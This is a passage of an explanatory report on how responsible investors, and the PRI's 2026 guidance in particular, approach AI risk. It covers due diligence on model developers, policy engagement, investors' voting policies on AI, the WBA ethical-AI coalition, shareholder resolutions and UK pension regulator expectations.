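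The other tools come closer to these questions. Neervoort and Rang suggest asking whether the board has discussed how the company's systems were designed, trained and tested. Alphinity and CSIRO ask whether independent experts evaluate a model, particularly if it is a foundation model, which other companies build products on. The OECD's examples of high-risk uses include making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop. The OECD also wants developers to consider theft and insider misuse before they release a model, and to set a high bar for bringing back one that has proved harmful. *Investor responsibility in the age of AI*, from the Australasian responsible investment association RIAA, goes furthest, with a question on how a company is planning for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities.

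The PRI podcast names Anthropic and Microsoft as examples of leading practice for their transparency, engagement with investors and responsible AI frameworks. Transparency helps investors ask better questions, but a company may still take the risks it discloses.

The OECD notes that so few companies develop general-purpose AI that their customers may find it difficult or impossible to leave them. It calls such companies "control points" and suggests concentrating due diligence on them, which gives some reassurance about everyone who relies on them. An investor could use one good conversation with a model developer to cover a risk shared by hundreds of holdings. That conversation wouldn't cover how a supermarket uses an AI hiring tool, because the developer of the underlying model may not know the tool exists.

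### Engaging on public policy

Some of these problems are too large to resolve through conversations with companies, and in 2026 the PRI's staff began to recommend policy work as well. In their PRI post on the Geneva meeting, Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams argue that investors who engage early have an unusual chance to shape the rules, because there is little regulation so far and many governments are looking for models. Speakers mainly cited the EU's AI Act and Singapore's framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The advice is consistent with the PRI's *Our policy approach*, which describes policy engagement as a "natural and necessary extension" of investors' fiduciary duties.

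Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams don't say which rules investors should support. For the hiring tool, investors could support a rule like New York City's, mentioned by Dotan and Pandian, which bars employers from using AI to hire people without a bias audit. If other governments did the same, every large employer would have an audit figure to show its shareholders, and careful companies would no longer bear a cost that their competitors avoid. But a pension fund may also own shares in the software company, which might earn more under a weaker law. The PRI's advice doesn't cover what the fund should do in that case.

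The fund can at least find out what its companies are telling governments. RIAA suggests asking whether a company is advocating, directly or through its industry group, for rules that would prevent catastrophic consequences. If the fund doesn't ask, it could call for bias audits without knowing that companies it partly owns are paying lobbyists to oppose them.

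## How have investors and critics responded, and has practice changed?

Few people have commented publicly on the PRI's AI guidance. Critics have written more about responsible investors in general, and the two most direct critiques don't discuss the PRI's posts on AI.

### Reactions to the PRI's guidance

One press article, ION Analytics' *Private equity's slow start on AI governance*, does discuss the March 2026 post by Abrams. Published about three months later, it repeats his steps without criticising them. Its interviews with private fund managers (GPs) are more informative, because they show what can happen when an investor asks such questions.

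When Peter Dunbar's team at StepStone, which invests in private funds, first asked GPs about AI risk, the GPs most often replied that they were deploying AI as quickly as they could. They apparently thought the risk was falling behind. Abrams's step on energy and water raises another difficulty, because a company that buys AI may be willing to answer the question but have no figures. Menno Veeneklaas of Allegro Funds, an Australian private equity firm, said that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much power and water Allegro's use of Claude consumes, so Allegro knows only what it pays.

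Questions from clients can still change behaviour. Allegro adopted a policy on the ethical use of AI in 2025, after three of its ten largest investors (LPs) asked about it, and told its portfolio companies to use the policy as a template. According to ION Analytics, many other LPs don't ask because they don't know the subject or don't want to add to long disclosure requirements. It also reported, without naming a source, that the PRI hoped to help with a checklist of AI questions for LPs. Such a checklist could supply the wording that Abrams's one-line steps lack.

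Some practitioners share Abrams's view that AI fits into existing ESG work. Jessica Cairns of Alphinity told a PRI conference that AI is not a "risk in itself", according to Sustainable Investor's *Keeping Up with AI*. She thinks investors can best understand it through familiar factors such as privacy, cybersecurity and emissions.

Lorenzo Saa, a member of the PRI's board, worries that responsible investors are too cautious. In *PRI at 20*, Saa (2026) suggests that they have learned to look for ways to slow things down before looking for ways to direct them, and urges them to start using AI and help lead its development. He also wants them to engage with companies and governments on skills, education and the future of work. His employer, Clarity AI, sells AI tools to investors and would gain if they followed his advice to use AI.

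### Can an investor profit from AI and still be responsible?

Steven Okun, Megan Willis and Noemie Viterale, of the consultancy APAC Advisors, argue in Eco-Business that many investors are losing their claim to the word "responsible". They wrote the article, *Responsible investment's AI trilemma*, before Abrams's post, apparently in late 2025. They expect every business to adopt AI eventually, and the productivity gains to bring higher emissions, job losses and wider inequality. In their view, an investor who takes the gains without trying to reduce the harm is behaving like any other investor and should give up the label.

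They agree that investors should pursue the efficiency gains, and say investors would breach their fiduciary responsibility if they didn't. They object to adopting AI without mitigating its harms, but don't say how much return an investor should give up to protect workers or the climate. This raises the fiduciary dispute again, and their main answer is that the harm could eventually cost investors money too.

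Okun gave ION Analytics a more concrete version of that answer. He said a company that had cut jobs on the assumption of cheap AI could regret it if AI cost five times as much in three years. He also expects a political backlash against companies that boast of replacing people. A GP can take both risks seriously without deciding what it owes to people it has no relationship with.

Their evidence on jobs is weaker. They cite a World Economic Forum forecast of a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027, but the Forum's later forecast, cited by ION Analytics, is that total employment will grow through 2030, while nearly 60% of workers will need new skills. That still implies great disruption, and individual cases can be harsh. Despite Allegro's policy on ethical use, one of its companies, the childcare business Camp Australia, cut its local software team. Veeneklaas explained that a developer cost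 about A$200,000 a year in Australia and A$40,000 in Manila, while the coding tool Claude Code cost about US$1,000. By Okun's standard, Allegro and Camp Australia should be judged on how they treated the developers who lost their jobs.

In *Index investors can't shirk responsibility on big tech, AI and human rights* (March 2026), Gerald Pachoud and John Grova, who have both advised UN bodies on business and human rights, attacked the argument that the largest technology companies are too "crucial" for investors who own the whole market to sell. Investors who make this argument rely on a passage in OECD guidance. A relationship is crucial if it provides something essential that has no reasonable alternative source, and the OECD accepts that this may apply to categories of companies that investors need for diversification.

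The passage protects those investors less than they suppose. The OECD adds that the idea is less likely to apply to a specific company, so a fund that must own technology shares could still sell its shares in one technology company. Pachoud and Grova also say that a crucial relationship doesn't end the investor's responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles. The investor should press harder and, if that fails, consider selling or accept the consequences of staying invested. They reject the argument that an index fund has no choice, because someone chose the index and wrote the mandate.

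*Responsible investment 2025*, from Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), shows how an index investor can respond to criticism. NBIM runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund under a finance ministry mandate that requires the highest possible return at acceptable risk, and it describes itself as a minority shareholder that doesn't dictate companies' decisions. The ministry can change that mandate, though NBIM can't, and a pension fund that hires an index manager can likewise choose a different index. This defence is therefore weaker for asset owners than for the managers they instruct.

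Asset owners can defend their technology holdings on financial grounds. According to Pachoud and Grova, Norway suspended its rules on excluding companies after the finance minister raised concerns that the fund's Ethics Council was preparing to examine major technology holdings. The minister argued that selling on that scale would threaten returns. For example, if technology companies make up a fifth of an index and gain 30% in a year while everything else gains 10%, the index returns 14% and a fund without those companies returns 10%. If technology shares fell instead, that fund would do better than the index. Funds that sell themselves as sustainable face the same choice. *How institutional investors are scrutinising sustainable funds' tech stock dependence* (Hawker, 2026) reports strong returns but growing doubts about these funds' technology holdings.

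Investors may achieve little by pressing some companies harder. Mark Zuckerberg controlled 57% of the votes at Meta in 2024 with 13.6% of the shares, according to Sustainable Investor's *Racist Robots and the Rise of AI Activism*. Other shareholders can't outvote him, so under Pachoud and Grova's argument they would soon face the question of whether to sell.

The legal limits may loosen in Britain. In December 2025 the PRI welcomed a government commitment to issue statutory guidance clarifying that pension trustees' duties include system-level considerations, the impacts of the companies a scheme invests in, and the living standards of its members. Trustees who wanted to act on AI's harm to workers would then have less reason to fear that doing so is illegal.

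### What signatories have done

Several signatories published AI policies before the PRI offered general guidance. NBIM published *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, in August 2023. It holds boards accountable for AI and expects companies to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems. It also calls for independent checks and regular audits, and places a particular responsibility on companies that develop or own AI. A year later, Smith Ihenacho said that companies still needed to build much more competence, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). Her view matters to boards because the fund NBIM manages owned about 1.5% of all listed shares.

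Scottish Widows, a British pension provider, made AI and ethics a stewardship priority in 2023 and has since worked on the subject with asset managers. Scottish Widows' *The AI challenge* recommends that investors ask how companies test for bias, explain decisions and keep people in control of high-impact uses.

Railpen, which manages about £34 billion of British railway pensions, has the most developed approach of the three. *Responsible AI*, an article on the investment website Top1000funds, describes the AI governance framework that Railpen published in 2025 with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability. Railpen first works out whether each company builds AI, uses it or does both, how much the company depends on it and how its industry uses it. It gives priority to the companies where AI matters most. Railpen's *Voting Policy 2026* page shows that it released a second report in September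 2026, on assessing companies' AI exposure and governance.

These investors differ on when they would vote against a director. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief by the American shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, quotes the wording used by Railpen and by two US public pension funds, one in San Francisco and one in Vermont.

| Investor | When it may vote against a director over AI |
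|---|---|
| Railpen | The company falls short of expectations, and there is evidence of "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance |
| San Francisco Employees' Retirement System | Poor oversight or management of AI has materially harmed shareholders, and the board's oversight, response or disclosure is insufficient |
| Vermont Pension Investment Commission | Poor oversight or management has materially affected shareholders; Vermont then reviews each case |
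| Scottish Widows | No fixed trigger, but voting can be a way to escalate where transparency or risk management is lacking |
| NBIM | No trigger in its published view on AI |

Suppose the supermarket's hiring tool has wrongly rejected thousands of older applicants and nobody has sued. Railpen could vote against the responsible director if it judged the harm egregious and the controls inadequate. San Francisco and Vermont would do so only after shareholders had been harmed. But Railpen also requires evidence of severe harm, so probably none of the three would vote against a director who had merely neglected AI. Railpen didn't mention that requirement when it announced its 2025 policy, which made the policy sound stricter than it is.

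Other investors have concentrated on dialogue. In 2025 CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, asked executives at 18 companies how AI was affecting workers in industries such as retail, restaurants and healthcare. Federated Hermes focuses on smaller makers of business and consumer software, because their managers are easier to reach and their products determine how many people encounter AI. Legal & General's asset management arm expects companies to name a director or committee to oversee AI and to train the board at least once a year. Royal London Asset Management published its own expectations, *Sustainable and Ethical AI Investor Expectations*, in June 2026.

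### The coalition that won a PRI award

Investors have also acted together through the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), a non-profit that assesses large companies. Its coalition on ethical AI has approached technology companies since 2022. By January 2026 it included 64 investors with US$11.3 trillion in assets, according to Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot*. Amundi, Fidelity International, Candriam and Boston Common Asset Management help lead the coalition.

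Since 2024 the coalition has asked each company to publish ethical principles for AI, show strong oversight, explain how it applies the principles in its products, and assess the effects of AI on human rights, especially in high-risk uses.

In September 2023, 52 of the 200 technology companies that the WBA assesses (26%) had basic AI principles, according to Sustainable Investor's *In the Eye of the AI Storm*. The share had risen to 38% in the count published in January 2026. Progress has slowed, with 19 companies publishing principles for the first time in 2024 and only nine in 2025. Oracle, the chip maker TSMC and Uber were among the companies without any AI principles.

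Companies have made the most progress on the least demanding request. None of the 200 companies disclosed the results of a human rights impact assessment, and only 19% had committed to an international or regional AI framework or written respect for human rights into their principles. The coalition got replies from 52 of the 76 companies it contacted, but the large American cloud companies, whose decisions affect the most customers, avoided dialogue.

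The coalition may have prompted some of the new principles. Companies were also preparing for the EU's AI Act in those years, and some would have published principles anyway. Comparing companies the coalition contacted with similar ones it did not contact would help separate the coalition's effect from the Act's.

Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams call the coalition an excellent example of how investors can press for lower AI risk. It has organised investors well, but so far it has mostly produced documents.

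### Voting policies and shareholder resolutions

Majority Action found in February 2026 that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. Yet in a survey of 800 institutional investors that Majority Action cites, 96% said they were actively investing in AI-related opportunities.

Large funds may still act on AI when their voting policies don't mention it. CalSTRS, one of the biggest US public pension funds, questioned 18 companies even though its voting policy had no AI wording. A fund can also support an AI resolution case by case. But a written policy lets directors know in advance what could lose them votes, and American directors get almost no such warning from their largest shareholders. Majority Action blames this on narrow readings of fiduciary duty, political attacks on ESG and the lack of federal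 rules. It expects new state laws on AI to give investors a stronger basis for acting.

Some managers are handing voting decisions to AI. JP Morgan and Wells Fargo have announced they will replace outside voting advisers with internal AI systems. Majority Action warns that a system trained mainly on past votes and financial measures could have trouble with risks to the whole economy. A manager with no written view on AI would also have little guidance to give its system on the subject.

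Support for shareholder resolutions has been uneven. In 2024, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, an American group of shareholder advocates, recorded 14 resolutions on AI. Trillium Asset Management's resolution asking Alphabet to give a board committee formal oversight of AI won 7.5% of all votes, Sustainable Investor reported. The misinformation resolutions that Makinde and Lee describe won around half of the independent vote at Meta and Alphabet that year. The independent vote excludes insiders such as founders, so it better reflects outside shareholders' views, but it can't overrule a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

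Shareholders voted on 18 AI proposals in 2025, according to Majority Action. Eight won more than 20% of the independent vote, and five of those won more than 30%. Support of 30% is enough to worry a board but far too little to pass a resolution.

According to the *Proxy Voting Season Overview 2026* from Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, environmental and social resolutions in the United States fell in 2026 to their lowest level in several years. Robeco attributes the fall to regulatory changes and a political backlash. Shareholders increasingly proposed resolutions on governance and risk management instead, including the responsible use of AI. This doesn't show that more shareholders voted for such resolutions. The PRI's *Resolution Database* lists an April 2026 proposal at Bank of Nova Scotia, from the Quebec shareholder group MÉDAC, on AI oversight that would "preserve the human dimension".

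### Concern without a common method

Investors' concern about AI has outpaced their policies on it. At the PRI's 20th anniversary event in London in 2026, 66% of poll respondents thought AI had at least as much downside potential as climate risk over the next five years. That figure includes people who thought the two risks were equal, and the five-year horizon makes AI look riskier by comparison because much of the damage from climate change will come later. The respondents had also chosen to attend a responsible investment event, so they may not be typical of investors.

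The audience at another anniversary session was less pessimistic. According to Saa, 51% said AI was mainly an opportunity for investors and 49% said it was mainly a risk. The two results are compatible, since an investor can expect large gains from AI and still fear a large loss. Saa's audience considered social effects, such as job losses and concentrated power, the biggest risk. By contrast, Investment Week's *Two thirds of investors flag AI boom as biggest ESG risk* (2026) reports that two thirds of institutional investors and intermediaries in a Capital Group study chose AI's environmental consequences as the most significant ESG risk in the near future.

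Investors also lack a common disclosure framework and comparable indicators for trustworthy AI, so they struggle to tell companies that manage AI risks well from those that only promise to. Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, published on the OECD's AI website in October 2026, that investors often discuss trustworthiness but rarely assess it. Caira and colleagues, who write in their own names, see growing interest in all parts of the market. But AI companies received 61% of venture capital in 2025, so investors are committing very large sums before they have agreed on how to judge these investments.

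The UK's Pensions Regulator made more specific demands the same month. According to Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on "hidden" AI risks in pension portfolios*, it expects trustees to add up their direct and indirect exposure to AI across the whole portfolio and test how the portfolio would cope with severe but plausible market stress. It also expects them to check whether diversification would still work in a downturn, question their advisers and managers, and then take proportionate action.

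For example, a pension scheme might own an index fund, bonds that finance data centres and a stake in a private technology fund. These are different kinds of asset, but all three could lose value if spending on AI collapsed. The guidance would help trustees discover this shared risk, but not whether a company's hiring software discriminates, because it covers financial concentration rather than how companies treat people. Trustees could therefore do everything the regulator expects without ever asking a company about its use of AI.

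British trustees now face a regulator's expectation on concentration, which probably influences them more than the voluntary suggestion in the PRI's post on the Geneva meeting.

### Did the PRI cause any of this?

It is hard to credit the PRI's 2026 guidance with most of these changes, because they predate it. The WBA's coalition began work in 2022, NBIM and Scottish Widows acted in 2023, and Railpen adopted its voting trigger for 2025. Abrams cites Railpen, NBIM and Scottish Widows, along with Nuveen and TD Asset Management, as signatories that had already begun, so he was learning at least as much from them as they could have learned from him. The PRI's award to the coalition likewise recognised work that investors were already doing, although it may have helped the coalition to recruit.

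Royal London's expectations and Railpen's second report came after Abrams's post, but the timing alone doesn't show that he influenced either, and Railpen was building on its own framework from the year before. Majority Action attributes European and British investors' lead partly to the EU's AI Act and to broader interpretations of fiduciary duty. Those explanations fit the gap between Europe and the United States better than the PRI's guidance does, since signatories in both places could read the same posts.

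The PRI may have had an earlier and less visible influence. It had spent years encouraging investors to question companies and vote on ESG issues, and signatories could do the same on AI without new guidance. It had also run a workshop for venture capital investors and an online forum on generative AI. The clearest account of cause and effect comes from Allegro, which adopted a policy after three large LPs asked about AI. That was in 2025, before Abrams's post, and Veeneklaas didn't say what prompted the LPs to ask.
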